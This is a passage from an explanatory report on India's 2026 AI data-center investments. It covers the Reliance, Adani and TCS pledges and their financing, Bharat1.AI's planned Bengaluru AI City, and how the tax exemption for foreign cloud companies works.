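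Rules about where companies keep data are a stronger reason to build in India than market size alone, since a company could serve many Indian users from Singapore. The requirements are strictest in finance, according to The Next Web, and three of the four early customers that Microsoft named in Hyderabad are financial companies: HDFC Bank, Bajaj Finserv and PB Pay. HDFC already uses Microsoft's region in Pune and wants Hyderabad as a disaster backup. Data rules can create demand for more than one region, because a bank that must keep both its data and its backup in India needs two sites far enough apart that one flood or power failure won't affect both.

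AI services raise the same issue because a question to a chatbot may contain confidential information. In 2025 Microsoft said it would start processing Copilot requests within India by the end of the year, at least "under normal operations". This was meant to suit government bodies, banks and hospitals. Zee Business' *Google to invest $15 billion in Visakhapatnam* reported that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, promised the Visakhapatnam hub would "house data locally".

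Response time matters too, but less for some kinds of AI. A signal in a fiber-optic cable takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers, so a server 4,000 kilometers away adds at least 40 milliseconds to each question and answer. This can be a problem for a voice assistant or a payment system that exchanges many messages, but someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's long answer wouldn't notice. Smith's own example was less buffering on YouTube.

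The companies could also serve other countries from India, which is what the government most wants. Google has the clearest plans. It said in 2025 that the hub would meet demand "across India and around the world", and the new cables would make that practical. Microsoft's Hyderabad region is for organizations in India and elsewhere in Asia, according to Rediff, though all the early customers that Microsoft named are Indian. The "export growth" in Amazon's plan refers instead to goods that Indian businesses sell abroad through its online store.

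Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all made their pledges by 10 December 2025, more than seven weeks before Sitharaman proposed the new tax holiday, so it is unlikely to explain them. The tax holiday could still make foreign customers more attractive.

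## What Reliance, Adani and Tata have promised

Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, have together promised about $210 billion, three times as much as Google, Microsoft and Amazon combined. Reliance earns most of its money from oil refining, telecoms and shops, while Adani's businesses range from ports to power plants. Neither has run data centers at close to the scale it now plans. A third conglomerate, Tata, has a much smaller plan, but OpenAI is already a customer.

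### Reliance

Mukesh Ambani, who chairs Reliance, announced at the AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026 that Reliance and its telecom arm, Jio, would invest ₹10 lakh crore (10 trillion rupees) over seven years, starting that year. "India cannot afford to rent intelligence," he said (Kariappa, 2026, *AI Impact Summit*). The investment was worth $109.8 billion at the time. The rupee has since lost value, and at the exchange rate in Reliance's accounts for March 2026 the investment is worth about $105 billion.

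Reliance's main site is Jamnagar, on the coast of Gujarat, where it runs the world's largest oil refining complex. According to Outlook Business' *Ambani, Adani Pledge $210 Bn For India's AI Push*, Reliance wants to build gigawatt-scale data centers there and draw on up to 10 GW of surplus green power. It would also put small edge sites across Jio's network, so that a voice assistant in Kolkata, for example, wouldn't have to send every request to Gujarat. Ambani didn't give a total capacity or say how much of the money would go to each part.

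He did promise the first 120 MW for later in 2026. At the company's annual meeting in June, he set the end of the year as the deadline and said that Reliance was already installing Nvidia's GB300 chips (Yadav, 2026, *Reliance AGM 2026*). The first batch can run AI models as fast as 75,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick, and the full 120 MW could match more than 200,000. The actual number of chips is much lower, since one GB300 is as fast as several H100s. The site doesn't appear to have opened by early December, less than a month before the deadline. If it opens, it will add about 7 percent to the capacity India had in the middle of 2026.

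In June, Reliance also agreed to build a 168 MW data center at Jamnagar within two years for Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. Reliance will design, build and run the site and supply its renewable power and network links, and Meta will lease capacity, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). Meta had already invested $5.7 billion in Jio's parent company, Jio Platforms, in 2020. At KPMG's construction cost for Mumbai, the data center would cost about $1.1 billion, or 1 percent of Reliance's pledge.

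Reliance plans a bigger project in Andhra Pradesh, an AI data center and a cable landing station for ₹1.08 trillion (about $11 billion), according to Business Standard's *Adani firm gets approval for ₹1.04 trillion Odisha data centre park* (2026). This is probably part of the pledge and, if so, accounts for about a tenth of it.

### Whether Reliance can afford it

Spread evenly over seven years, the pledge comes to ₹1.43 lakh crore a year, almost exactly what the whole group invested in the financial year that ended in March 2026. Reliance Industries' *Financial performance and review* puts its capital spending that year at ₹1.44 lakh crore ($15.2 billion), much of it for oil, chemicals and new energy. So Reliance would have to double its investment or cut most of its current spending on everything else.

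Reliance's finances are strong enough for a big program. Its net debt (borrowing minus cash) was ₹1.25 lakh crore ($13.2 billion) in March. Its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA), a rough measure of the cash a business produces, were ₹2.08 lakh crore for the year, according to Reliance Industries' *Consolidated Results for Quarter / Year Ended 31st March, 2026* (2026). Reliance could in principle clear its net debt with about seven months of EBITDA.

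If Reliance doubled its investment, it would spend ₹2.87 lakh crore a year, at least ₹79,000 crore ($8.4 billion) more than its EBITDA, before paying any tax, interest or dividends. If it borrowed only that shortfall each year and its earnings stayed flat, net debt would rise from 0.6 times EBITDA now to more than three times by the end of the seven years. A company can survive with that much debt, but Reliance would no longer be a cautious borrower.

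Reliance's earnings have grown fast. Business Standard's *Powered by fuel earnings, Reliance Industries tops Sep quarter estimates* (2026) reports that Reliance was the first Indian company to earn more than ₹50,000 crore in half a year. But oil refining and chemicals produced over 80 percent of the growth in revenue and operating profit in the September quarter, when the crisis in the Middle East had pushed up fuel prices. Reliance can't count on such margins for seven years. The stock market is a more lasting source of money. Jio listed in late October after investors applied for 22 times as many shares as were on offer. It could sell more shares to pay for data centers, though this would dilute Reliance's stake.

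There is little sign that the extra spending has begun. In the September quarter, seven months after Ambani promised to start "this year", Reliance described its capital spending as broadly flat from recent quarters, according to AlphaSense's *Reliance Industries Ltd Earnings*. Reliance may have shifted money from other businesses to AI within the same total, and spending could jump when servers arrive. But at the current rate, Reliance would have to invest in almost nothing else to reach ₹10 lakh crore in seven years. It spent ₹6.48 lakh crore on all its businesses over the past five years, according to Outlook Business' *Reliance invests ₹1.44 lakh cr on capex in FY26*.

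Stock analysts seem to treat Reliance's AI plan as an extra. After the October results they wrote mostly about fuel margins and weak retail profits, and Business Standard's *Recovery in retail growth, margins key triggers for Reliance Industries* (2026) lists AI next to satellites among "additional growth options". If analysts expected Reliance to double its investment soon, the cost would probably dominate their forecasts. They either expect the spending to come late or don't expect all of it to happen.

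### Adani

Adani said on 17 February that it would invest $100 billion by 2035 in AI data centers that run on renewable power. It expects this to lead to another $150 billion of spending on server manufacturing, cloud platforms and supporting industries. The $150 billion is a forecast of spending by others and shouldn't be counted as a pledge. The two sums add up to $250 billion, the same as Vaishnaw's total for all the infrastructure pledges at the summit, so the two totals are easy to confuse.

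Adani hopes to earn some of the $150 billion itself. In June it announced plans to form an alliance with Jabil, an American manufacturer, to make AI racks, transformers and cooling equipment in India, according to India Gazette's *Adani Enterprises, Jabil target a strategic alliance*. The two companies were still working on the contracts.

The group's main data center business is AdaniConneX, an equal joint venture with EdgeConneX, a data center company owned by the Swedish investment firm EQT. AdaniConneX has one site in operation, in Chennai, and is building others in Mumbai, Pune and Hyderabad, according to Business Standard's report on the Odisha project. EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports AdaniConneX Seeks About $1.5 Billion for Data-Center Growth* (2026) reports that Adani describes the venture's existing platform as 2 GW and wants to expand it to about 5 GW. The 2 GW must consist mostly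 of sites that Adani is still building or planning, because all of India had only about 1.8 GW in use in the middle of 2026.

Adani's share of the Google project in Visakhapatnam is up to $5 billion, a twentieth of its pledge, but the project's 1 GW could make up a fifth of Adani's 5 GW target. Adding up gigawatts from company announcements therefore risks a much larger double count than adding up dollars.

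In September the eastern state of Odisha approved another 1 GW Adani project, costing ₹1.04 trillion (about $11 billion). The state has set aside around 250 acres for it at Naraj. Adani is proposing the project through its subsidiary High Density Data Centre rather than AdaniConneX. Earlier that month, Adani and International Holding Company of Abu Dhabi had signed an agreement with Odisha for a ₹500 billion AI data center. An unnamed source told Business Standard that the larger project was a standalone venture.

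Adani's overall pledge of $100 billion works out to $20 billion per gigawatt, more than the $11 billion in Odisha, the $15 billion for Google's hub (including servers and cables), or the $6.6 billion for construction alone in Mumbai. The pledge probably includes a lot of computing equipment, power plants, or both.

In June 2025 Adani's founder and chairman, Gautam Adani, told shareholders that the group would invest $15 to $20 billion a year across all its businesses for five years. Its data center pledge averages $10 billion a year, which would take at least half of that budget. He put the group's net debt at 2.6 times EBITDA, more than four times Reliance's ratio. Adani therefore has less room to borrow than Reliance, though its partners and tenants can cover part of the cost.

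The loans known so far are small compared with the pledge. In November 2026 AdaniConneX was discussing borrowing about $1.5 billion for five to seven years from foreign banks, including DBS of Singapore and First Abu Dhabi Bank. Its subsidiaries had earlier taken an $800 million bridge loan, a short-term loan to be replaced with longer-term money, for five projects at Ellikatta in Telangana. The two total about $2.3 billion, which would cover less than three months of the average spending needed to meet the pledge. Still, large international banks are at least willing to discuss lending to the venture, and that is better evidence of what it can afford than a target for 2035.

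### Tata and OpenAI

Tata's plan comes from Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which makes most of its money running software and computer systems for other businesses. At the February summit, TCS announced OpenAI as the first customer of its new data center unit, as part of Stargate, OpenAI's worldwide program to obtain computing capacity. They will start with 100 MW and could expand to 1 GW. Only the first 100 MW is planned, and the rest is an option that OpenAI can wait to use until it knows whether it needs the space.

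In September TCS's HyperVault unit secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to 1 GW. It expects to invest up to ₹70,000 crore with its partners, "in line with customer demands", according to The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026). That is up to $7.4 billion, according to The Express Tribune's *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion* (2026). The cost per gigawatt is only a little above KPMG's figure for Mumbai, so the investment probably covers buildings, power equipment and cooling, but not chips, which tenants would supply. TCS hasn't publicly said whether this campus will host OpenAI's 100 MW, though it would be an obvious place for it.

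OpenAI will be a tenant, and others will pay for construction. Before the Hyderabad announcement, TCS and the American private equity firm TPG had committed up to ₹18,000 crore ($1.9 billion) to HyperVault, according to *AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad* (Hart, 2026). TPG will provide at most ₹8,820 crore, or 49 percent, which leaves at least ₹9,180 crore for TCS if both companies invest the full amount. Even then, HyperVault would need another ₹52,000 crore for a full gigawatt, presumably mostly from lenders. Hart reports a target opening date of 2 June 2028, the anniversary of Telangana's statehood.

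TCS can easily afford its share of the ₹18,000 crore, which is less than a fifth of the roughly ₹48,500 crore profit it made in the year to March 2025. It also had almost no bank debt. Shareholders would notice the spending more than creditors would, because TCS has traditionally needed few buildings or machines and paid out most of its profit.

### From solar farm to server

Reliance and Adani are trying to combine energy and computing in one group. An ordinary data center company buys land, applies for a grid connection, pays a utility for electricity and rents fiber links from a telecom company. Reliance has land and a port at Jamnagar, solar farms across the gulf in Kutch, and a telecom company with more than 500 million subscribers. Reliance can plan the power plant and the data center together, and keep the profit that a utility or network operator would otherwise make.

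A data center with a steady load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year, which costs about $700 million at KPMG's price for Mumbai of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a group could supply its own power for 5 cents, which is a plausible figure, it would save about $260 million a year on a data center that cost $6.6 billion to build. It could keep the savings or charge tenants less.

Solar power alone won't run a data center through the night, so Reliance would also need batteries or the grid to even out the supply. If its 10 GW refers to the peak output of its panels, they would produce about 2 to 2.5 GW on average over a year, which is still enough for far more than the 288 MW it has announced at Jamnagar.

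Tata's plan fits this model least. The Tata Group owns a large electricity company, but TCS has said only that the Hyderabad campus will use green energy. TCS's advantage is that many corporate customers already trust it with their computer systems.

Cheap power and land don't guarantee tenants. The table shows the customers that the three groups have announced for their main projects.

| Project | Developer | Tenant | Capacity | Expected |
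|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamnagar, first phase | Reliance | None named | 120 MW | End of 2026 |
| Jamnagar, Meta site | Reliance | Meta | 168 MW | By mid-2028 |
| Visakhapatnam | AdaniConneX and Nxtra | Google | About 1 GW | First phase in 2028 |
| Taloja, Navi Mumbai | AdaniConneX | CoreWeave | 240 MW | From mid-2028 |
| Location not announced | TCS | OpenAI | 100 MW | No date given |
| Hyderabad | TCS | None named | Up to 1 GW | Opening in June 2028 |
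| Naraj, Odisha | Adani | None named | 1 GW | No date given |

The projects with named tenants total about 1.5 GW, two thirds of it for Google. Building that much would cost about $10 billion at the Mumbai price, less than 5 percent of what the three groups have promised. All four tenants are American. CoreWeave, which has an option on up to 240 MW more at Taloja, rents out GPUs to other companies, so it needs its own customers to fill the space.

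Reliance can also use its data centers itself. It is developing AI services in 22 Indian languages for farmers, shopkeepers, patients and students, and plans to add an assistant to Jio's phone calls. These services could use the first 120 MW of capacity, but Reliance has promised to make AI affordable, and it isn't clear that very small payments from millions of people will cover the cost of the chips.

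Reliance and Adani also can't supply their own chips. Reliance's pledge of ₹10 lakh crore would cover the construction of more than 16 GW of data centers, about nine times what India has now, so much of the money must be for servers and power. Buying more of the servers itself would make Reliance more dependent on Nvidia and American export policy, and increase its losses if the chips go out of date before they have earned back their cost. If tenants bring their own servers, as Meta probably will at Jamnagar, Reliance takes less risk but earns only rent and fees, and it will struggle to spend the full amount. The solar farms are the safest part of the investment, because Reliance could sell their electricity to someone else.

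## Bharat1.AI's planned Humanity AI City in Bengaluru

Bharat1.AI, a new company far smaller than Reliance, Adani or Tata, announced at the summit on 17 February 2026 that it would build a "Humanity-First AI City" in Bengaluru, the center of India's technology industry. Researchers could use the AI City to test AI agents and robots in real surroundings. The project would start with the B1 AI Superpark, a 500,000-square-foot research campus in Sarjapura, on the southeastern edge of Bengaluru. It consists mostly of offices and laboratories, though news reports often mentioned it alongside the big data center plans.

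### What the company wants to test

In its press release, which appears in IT Voice's *Bharat1.AI Unveils Plan to Build the World's First Humanity centric AI City*, the company argues that internet data isn't a good enough basis for AI agents or "physical AI", and that developers should test both in realistic conditions before using them widely. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions. "Physical AI" is the industry's term for AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines.

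In the first phase, Bharat1.AI wants to run controlled trials, develop checks for agents and robots to pass before deployment, and build "world models" of a city. A world model predicts how an environment will change, such as where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and is trained on data from cameras and other sensors.

The argument for a special site is stronger for robots than for software. A robot that works in a quiet laboratory can fail in a crowded corridor, and the internet has little data on touch and force. Developers can test a software agent almost anywhere, on copies of websites and office programs. But thousands of agents dealing with each other and with real people are harder to simulate, so a large campus might help test them.

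The company also wants to explore linking AI agents to Aadhaar, India's national digital identity system. Its chief executive, Umakant Soni, explained at a conference reported in Entrepreneur India's *TIS 2026* (2026) that when an agent acts for someone, other people need to know whom it represents. He imagines people sending their agents to work for companies and collecting the pay. Proof of identity would not stop an agent from misunderstanding its owner or falling under someone else's control. Bharat1.AI would need the government's cooperation, since a public authority runs Aadhaar.

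### Founders, partners and Nvidia

Soni founded Bharat1.AI with Subhashis Banerjee and Sireesh Kupendra. Soni worked on chatbots as early as 2009 and later helped found Pi Ventures, a venture capital firm, and ARTPARK, a robotics and AI incubator at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru. According to Aishwarya Lakshmi T's *Karnataka plans next phase of AI, robotics and deep-tech expansion*, ARTPARK has supported 36 companies with a combined value of more than ₹1,700 crore (about $180 million). That experience is relevant, but building a district for 25,000 people is very different from running an incubator.

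The company named six research partners:

- the Airawat Research Foundation at IIT Kanpur, a public engineering university
- the Wadhwani School of AI and Intelligent Systems, also at IIT Kanpur
- SPARC, a center for AI safety and privacy at IISc
- IIT Ropar, another public engineering university
- BITS Pilani, a private university
- the iSPIRT Foundation, a think tank for the Indian software industry

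Bharat1.AI said researchers from these institutions would work together on robots, transport and other systems. It did not say how many people or how much money each institution would contribute. Kanpur, Ropar and Pilani are in northern India, well over 1,000 kilometers from Bengaluru, so many of the researchers would have to move or work remotely.

Nvidia joined about a week after the announcement. Its role seems more modest than that of a joint developer, which is how The Hans India's *Nvidia Teams Up with Bharat1 to Launch Massive AI Superpark in Bengaluru* makes it sound. According to Entrepreneur India's *Bharat1 AI City to Set Up AI Superpark in Bengaluru* (2026), Nvidia will provide software, technical expertise and unspecified "advanced infrastructure". Startups on the campus can also join Inception, Nvidia's support program for young companies, and meet venture capital firms through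 a related network.

Neither report mentions a number of GPUs or any investment by Nvidia. Inception accepts startups from around the world, so a company doesn't need to be in Sarjapura to join. Banerjee said that Indian startups struggle to get computing power, large foreign customers and patient investors. Nvidia's programs could help with all three, but an introduction to an investor doesn't guarantee funding.

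### Whether 10,000 people would fit

The company promised room for more than 10,000 researchers and other innovators by the end of 2026, and for more than 25,000 people in the full district.

| | First campus | Full district |
|---|---|---|
| Floor space | 500,000 sq ft | About 4 million sq ft |
| People | Over 10,000 | Over 25,000 |
| Floor space per person | 50 sq ft | 160 sq ft |
| Land | Not given | 70 acres |
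| Timing | End of 2026 | Expansion over 36 months, to February 2029 |

Fifty square feet (4.6 square meters) per person is very little. Indian offices often allow about 100, including corridors and meeting rooms, and robotics laboratories need more. At the 160 square feet per person planned for the full district, the first campus would hold only about 3,100 people.

Ten thousand people could fit if they shared desks. If each came in two days out of five, about 4,000 would be there on an average day, with 125 square feet each. The company could also count members who visit occasionally or work elsewhere. Soni told the Deccan Herald that the park would first house close to 10,000 researchers and later grow to 25,000 "globally", which might include people outside Bengaluru. But in May he described 25,000 people, 25,000 AI agents and thousands of robots together on the 70-acre site.

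Bharat1.AI may find it harder to attract 10,000 people to the campus than to make room for them. If the average startup brought 30 employees, the campus would need more than 330 startups to reach that number, about nine times as many companies as ARTPARK has supported. A few large companies could fill the space much faster. Bharat1.AI hopes to attract them too, but it hasn't named any as tenants.

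The plans for the full district are easier to believe, at least in terms of space. Seventy acres is about 3 million square feet, so four-story buildings on a third of the land would provide the planned floor area. The first campus is not unusually large for Bengaluru either. In May the office provider Smartworks leased about 492,000 square feet in a single deal on the nearby Outer Ring Road, according to Realtynmore's *Smartworks Expands Bengaluru Footprint with 4.92 Lakh Sq. Ft. Office Lease* (2026).

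### What an exabyte a year would take

Bharat1.AI also expects the district to generate nearly one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of "4D data" a year for AI research. The term presumably means three-dimensional recordings that change over time. Divided among 25,000 people, an exabyte a year comes to about 110 gigabytes per person per day.

People couldn't produce that much data by typing, but cameras easily could. A compressed high-definition video stream of 10 megabits per second produces 108 gigabytes in 24 hours, so the district would need roughly one continuously running camera per person. Robots could also supply much of the data. If 5,000 robots produced all of it, each would record about 550 gigabytes a day, which is realistic for a machine with several cameras and a laser scanner.

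The total also depends heavily on compression. About 170 high-definition cameras would produce an exabyte a year if the company stored every frame uncompressed. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how useful the data would be. A year of video from 25,000 desks would be very repetitive, while a much smaller set of recordings of robots failing and recovering could be valuable.

The company plans links of up to 400 gigabits per second from the first campus to major cloud platforms, which could carry an exabyte of data a year, or about 254 gigabits per second on average. Storage would be a bigger problem. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for quick-access cloud storage, one exabyte costs $20 million a month, and the next year's data would double the bill. Archive storage is much cheaper but slower to use, so the company would probably have to delete or archive most of what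 it records.

Soni hopes the project will become a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN, which is funded by governments, took almost 70 years from its founding to reach one exabyte of disk storage, in 2023.

Recording people on this scale also raises privacy questions. In its press release, Bharat1.AI didn't explain who would own the recordings, how long it would keep them, or how people on the site would give or refuse consent. Linking agents to Aadhaar would make the recordings more sensitive, because it could connect a person's legal identity to records of their movements and work.

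### Progress by December 2026

Reports disagree about whether the first campus was open in February. Republic World's *Bharat1.AI Unveils Humanity‑First AI City at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that it was expected to open at the end of the year. A week later, The Hans India described the campus as already built and operational. Firstpost's *Nvidia partners Bharat1 AI to build AI Superpark in Bengaluru* (2026) and Anand's *Nvidia and Bharat1 partnership to build AI Superpark in Bengaluru* did the same. The wording of these three later reports is so similar that they probably relied on the same press material, so they count as little more than one source.

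The building probably existed by then, since it would be very hard to build and fill 500,000 square feet of offices in ten months. In the press release, the year-end date applies to space for 10,000 people, and Republic World may have mistaken it for the opening date. "Operational" could mean only that tenants were able to move in.

Bharat1.AI doesn't appear to have published an occupancy figure, though its deadline is less than a month away. The last substantial public news of the project seems to be Soni's conference speech, reported on 1 May, in which he described plans for the site but didn't say how many people were already there. The company may have made progress without publicizing it, but there is no public evidence that the site has close to 10,000 people.

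Bharat1.AI has also published no budget and named no investor. Prashanth Prakash, a founding partner at the venture capital firm Accel, praised the project in the press release, but the company didn't say that Accel had invested. Bharat1.AI also doesn't appear to have disclosed who owns the 70 acres, whether it has the right to build there, or which permits it holds. The 36-month schedule for the wider test area is only an aspiration unless the company has the land and permits.

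### Other projects called AI cities

The Karnataka state government plans a much larger AI city at Bidadi, southwest of Bengaluru. The project has no known connection to Bharat1.AI. The New World's *Welcome to AI city* describes a $2.4 billion township on 9,000 acres, almost 130 times the area of Bharat1.AI's site. Farmers who would lose their land have been protesting the plan.

The "AI city" label is popular elsewhere too. In October, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh said his state was developing India's first AI city in Lucknow, according to Prokerala's *'Work underway to develop India's 1st AI city in Lucknow'* (2026). Separately, Karnataka has announced a state-sponsored AI university in Bengaluru, as Hindustan Times' *Karnataka to set up 1st govt-driven AI varsity* (2026) reported in July.

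### A research campus and the $200 billion

A research campus earns money by renting space to people, so it needs desks, laboratories and good transport. A large data center rents out space, power and cooling for machines, which requires a power supply as big as a city's but few permanent staff. TCS's Hyderabad campus, planned for up to 1 GW, would use liquid cooling for its densely packed GPUs, according to Hart.

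Bharat1.AI has published no figure in megawatts. At 5 watts per square foot, a rough figure for offices, the first campus would draw 2.5 MW and the full district 20 MW, a fiftieth of TCS's gigawatt. The campus could still have some computing of its own, and Anand describes it as suited to dense computing and large-scale model training. Even a small cluster would noticeably raise its power use, since ten racks at the density CapitaLand uses would need more than 1 MW.

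The fast links to cloud platforms suggest that most of the heavy computing will happen elsewhere. The company promises a delay of less than a millisecond on these links, which allows for only about 200 kilometers of fiber. Microsoft's nearest cloud region, in Chennai, is farther away than that. The figure must therefore apply either to servers in or near Bengaluru or to the point in the city where the campus connects to a cloud company's network.

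No official tally of the $200 billion is known to include Bharat1.AI. Roy doesn't mention it, and the government's statement of 2 March doesn't list it among the investors. Ministers could count the project under their broader definition, but they would need an investment figure for it. If offices cost $50 per square foot to build, a rough figure for India, the full 4 million square feet would cost about $200 million, or 0.1 percent of the target.

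The researchers could also become customers of the data centers that the $200 billion is meant to build. If 25,000 people each kept one GPU busy all day, at about 1.7 kilowatts per chip in a modern rack, they would need roughly 40 MW of servers, or a third of Reliance's first 120 MW at Jamnagar.

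## How the tax exemption for foreign cloud companies works

Foreign cloud companies feared that if they used a data center in India, the Indian government would tax part of what they earned from customers in other countries. The exemption in the February 2026 budget is meant to remove that risk until March 2047, and Vaishnaw said it could bring in $200 billion in investment. The Indian companies that run the data centers and sell to Indian customers still pay tax.

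### The fear of tax on worldwide income

A country normally taxes a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory. Even then, tax treaties let the country tax only the profit that the establishment earns. But it is hard to determine whether a server counts as an establishment, or how much of a cloud company's profit comes from it. The company may have no staff in India but use servers there to serve paying customers in Europe. According to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* (2026), placing one server in an Indian data center can start a dispute.

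India's Supreme Court increased the risk in July 2025 when it ruled against the hotel company Hyatt International. The court found that a company can have a permanent establishment in a building it neither owns nor leases, as long as the space is "at its disposal" for its main business. Tax officials began applying the same logic to foreign AI companies with continuous access to Indian servers, according to A2Z Taxcorp's *Budget 2026-27 may include clarifications on taxation of data centres*.

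Foreign companies pay 35 percent tax on profits taxable in India, while domestic companies pay 22 percent, according to Goreja's *CBDT unlikely to offer tax relief for foreign data centres soon*. In June 2025, two unnamed officials said the tax board was unlikely to offer foreign data center owners any relief, according to A2Z Taxcorp's *CBDT may not provide tax relief to foreign-owned data centres*. The budget reversed that position less than eight months later.

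### What the Finance Act exempts

The Finance Act 2026 added the exemption to India's income tax law from 1 April 2026. It lasts for 21 tax years, until 31 March 2047. The original wording appears in an annex to *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, published by the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. That wording exempts any income that a foreign company earns in India "by way of procuring data centre services". A company pays for services it procures, so the phrase presumably means income earned by using them.

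Any foreign company can qualify, not only the large cloud providers, but it must not own or operate the physical infrastructure or "any resources" of the data center. An Indian company has to do that. The government can easily tax the Indian company's profit, and the arrangement supports the foreign company's argument that it has no establishment of its own in India.

The data center's operator must be an Indian company, but it can be a subsidiary of the foreign cloud company. The finance ministry said the treatment is the same whether the data center is independent or belongs to the cloud company's group, according to Business Today's *Budget 2026* (2026). Indian ownership is therefore required only in a formal sense, since the operator's shareholders can be American, although ThePrint's *Who are the real winners in the cloud services tax holiday* (2026), an opinion article by the former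 senior official KBS Sidhu, calls it "non-negotiable".

The foreign company must make all sales to users in India through a reseller, an Indian company that buys the cloud service and sells it on. The Press Information Bureau says this keeps domestic transactions "within the tax net". The reseller can be a subsidiary of the foreign company, according to Taxmann's *[Analysis] Finance Bill 2026* (2026), so the rule doesn't guarantee business for independent Indian companies.

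When a data center belongs to the same group as its customer, the two can choose a price that leaves almost no profit in India. Tax law therefore requires the price that unrelated companies would agree on, which often leads to long disputes. The budget offers a safe harbour, a profit margin that the tax authority accepts without detailed checking. For these data centers the margin is 15 percent of costs, close to the 15.5 percent that the same budget set for IT services. An independent data center company doesn't need a safe harbour, because it negotiates its prices and pays tax on its actual profit. Sidhu's article applies the 15 percent to resellers too, but the official explanations apply it only to data centers.

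### A worked example

Suppose an American cloud company has an Indian subsidiary that runs a data center at a cost of 100 a year, including electricity, staff and wear on the servers. Under the safe harbour, the subsidiary charges its parent 115 and declares a profit of 15. The company tax rate is 22 percent. A 10 percent surcharge on that tax, and a 4 percent health and education levy on the tax and surcharge combined, bring the rate to about 25.2 percent, so the subsidiary pays 3.8 in tax.

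The parent sells cloud services to customers outside India for 200. It pays its subsidiary 115 and spends another 45 on software, engineers and marketing, which leaves a profit of 40. India doesn't tax this profit. Without the exemption, a tax officer might have decided that half of it came from the Indian servers. The tax on that half would have been at least 7, almost twice what the subsidiary pays in tax.

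In the same example, a customer in India pays the Indian reseller 20. The reseller pays the parent 16, spends 3 on sales and support, and keeps a profit of 1, on which it pays tax of about 0.25. If serving this customer costs the parent 6, the parent makes a further profit of 10.

| Company and sale | Income | Costs | Profit | Indian tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian subsidiary, data center services | 115 | 100 | 15 | 3.8 |
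| Foreign parent, customers abroad | 200 | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| Foreign parent, sale to the reseller | 16 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Indian reseller, customer in India | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.25 |

Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers the parent's profit of 10. In the Bloomberg Government article, two lawyers at the Indian firm AZB & Partners say that it doesn't cover services to Indian customers. Taxmann, a publisher of tax law, says that it does cover what the foreign company earns from the reseller. In Taxmann's example, an Indian customer pays the reseller ₹1.8 million a month. The reseller passes ₹1.35 million to a cloud company in Singapore, which owes no Indian tax on it.

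Taxmann is probably right that the exemption covers a foreign company's income from sales to Indian customers through a reseller. The law exempts "any income" that meets its conditions, and it would make little sense to require a reseller if those sales didn't qualify. The finance ministry also listed only the profits of the data center company and the reseller as taxable. The reseller rule therefore lets India tax only part of the profit from Indian customers, and only a small part if the reseller's margin is thin.

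Taxmann also argues that income from sales to customers abroad usually wouldn't be taxed in India even without the exemption, because it doesn't arise there. The Supreme Court's Hyatt ruling made that less certain. If a tax officer treats some of this income as arising in India, the exemption's wording is broad enough to cover it.

The safe harbour could still bring in substantial tax from a large data center. For example, a single Indian subsidiary might bear all the costs of a 1 GW, $15 billion site like Google's in Visakhapatnam. If it wrote off $6.5 billion of construction over 20 years and the other $8.5 billion over six, and paid $700 million a year for electricity, its annual costs would be about $2.4 billion. A 15 percent margin on those costs would give it a taxable profit of about $370 million and a tax bill of just over $90 million a year.

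### What changed in August 2026

The original exemption required several official approvals. The central government had to name each foreign company in a public notice. The data center had to belong to an approved scheme, and the electronics ministry had to name the data center separately. A company that met every other condition therefore still couldn't be sure it would qualify.

The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill removed these steps. The government introduced it on 4 August, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026). Parliament passed it on 10 August and the president signed it on 17 August, according to Outlook Business's *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act Get President's Assent* (2026). That article's description of the act matches the bill, so the data center changes probably became law as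 proposed. They apply from 1 April 2026, the day the exemption began.

| Condition | Finance Act 2026 | After the August act |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign company | Government must name it | No naming required |
| Data center | Approved scheme, and ministry must name it | Neither required, but tax rules can add conditions |
| Indian operator | Must own and operate the data center | Must operate it, but can own or lease it |
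| Foreign company's role | Can't own or operate any of the infrastructure | Same |
| Sales to users in India | Through an Indian reseller | Same |
| Reporting to the tax authority | Required | Same |
| Last day | 31 March 2047 | Same |

The tax department explained its reasons in answers published in TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*. The department said that the information companies must file is enough for the system to work. It also accepted a complaint that the ownership condition excluded Indian companies that run data centers in leased buildings.

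Leasing could matter in Visakhapatnam, for example, where Google's partners are leading the construction. Under the old wording, an Indian subsidiary of Google that leased a building from AdaniConneX and ran its own servers there might not have counted as owning the data center. The new wording should make its case much stronger.

In Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026), Nasscom, the Indian software industry's trade association, welcomed the end of case-by-case approval. Large groups sell cloud services through several subsidiaries, and Nasscom said a company's tax position shouldn't depend on which subsidiary an approval happened to name. It also warned the government against using the exemption to impose unrelated conditions on investment, capacity or sourcing. The act could allow such conditions, because it requires a data center to satisfy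 "such other conditions as may be prescribed", which the tax board can set by rule without going back to parliament.

### Legal questions that remain

Lawyers at the Indian firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan wrote in May that the original act left several questions unresolved (Vasudevan, Bhardwaj and Manaktala (2026), in *Rewiring digital nexus*). The August act settled some of them, but not whether a foreign company can bring its own servers.

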